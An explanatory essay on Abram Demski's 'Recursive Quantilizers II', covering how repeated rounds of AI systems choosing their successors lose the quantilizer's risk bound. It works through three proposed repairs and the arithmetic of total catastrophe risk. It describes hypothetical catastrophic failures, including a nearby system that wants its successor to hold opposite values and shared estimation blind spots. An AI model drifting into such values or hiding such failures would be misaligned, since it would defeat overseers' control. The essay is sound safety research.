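Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* considers when a process of repeated small steps should stop. In its scheme, each round produces AI systems that answer questions, including questions about how to choose the next systems. One system proposes a safe distribution of candidates, another proposes a way to score them, and a quantilizer picks from the top of the ranking. Demski notes that the quantilizer's bound on risk weakens with every round until no bound is left.

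He suggests three repairs, none of which he has worked out in full:

- The candidates should be close to the current system, so that designers have to assume only that catastrophic changes are rare nearby.
- Each new system should be better than all earlier ones, perhaps on several measures at once, such as its answers to example questions, the safety of its reasoning, and the quality of the distributions and scores it proposes.
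- Each new system should also carry a much lower risk of catastrophe, for example half the previous risk. If no candidate meets the conditions, the process stops.

The first repair is to limit the size of each step. Demski notes that a nearby system might differ only in preferring that its successor have the opposite values, so a small change now could lead to a disaster one step later. Designers would have to check closeness in the system's answers, then in its successors' answers, and so on. Each further check makes suitable candidates harder to find.

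The second repair would help if the measures had different errors. In the worked example, a process that used only the evaluator's score would never stop. If one of the other measures tracked loneliness, and loneliness rose once people passed 5, the process would stop near the best point. Adding measures that share the evaluator's error would not help, and every added measure makes the process more likely to stop while people could still gain.

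The third repair is the only one that bounds the total risk. If the first round has a 1 percent risk and every later round has half the risk of the one before, the total is at most

$$1\% + 0.5\% + 0.25\% + \dots = 2\%,$$

however many rounds there are. The rate of decline matters a great deal. If each round cuts the risk by only a tenth, the bound is 10 percent. If the risk stays at 1 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 independent rounds is about 39 percent.

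Halving the risk is also hard because quantilizing can increase it. A round that keeps the top half of the candidates can double the share of catastrophic ones, so the new systems would then have to screen out three quarters of the catastrophic candidates to end up with half the original share. In a round that keeps only the top tenth, they would have to screen out 95 percent. Demski hopes that each generation would be better at recognizing catastrophes than the last, but he doesn't see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

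The sum is also only as accurate as the estimates in it. Earlier systems estimate the risk of later ones, and Demski remarks that one bad estimate in the chain can itself be a catastrophe. Suppose every system overlooks the same kind of failure, one with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring in each round. The estimates would still add up to less than 2 percent, but the true risk over 50 rounds would be at least 22 percent.

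Designers would soon be unable to check such estimates by trial. After ten halvings, the permitted risk is about one in 100,000. To confirm a risk that low with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and for an anchor on human lives, each trial would involve a community of people.
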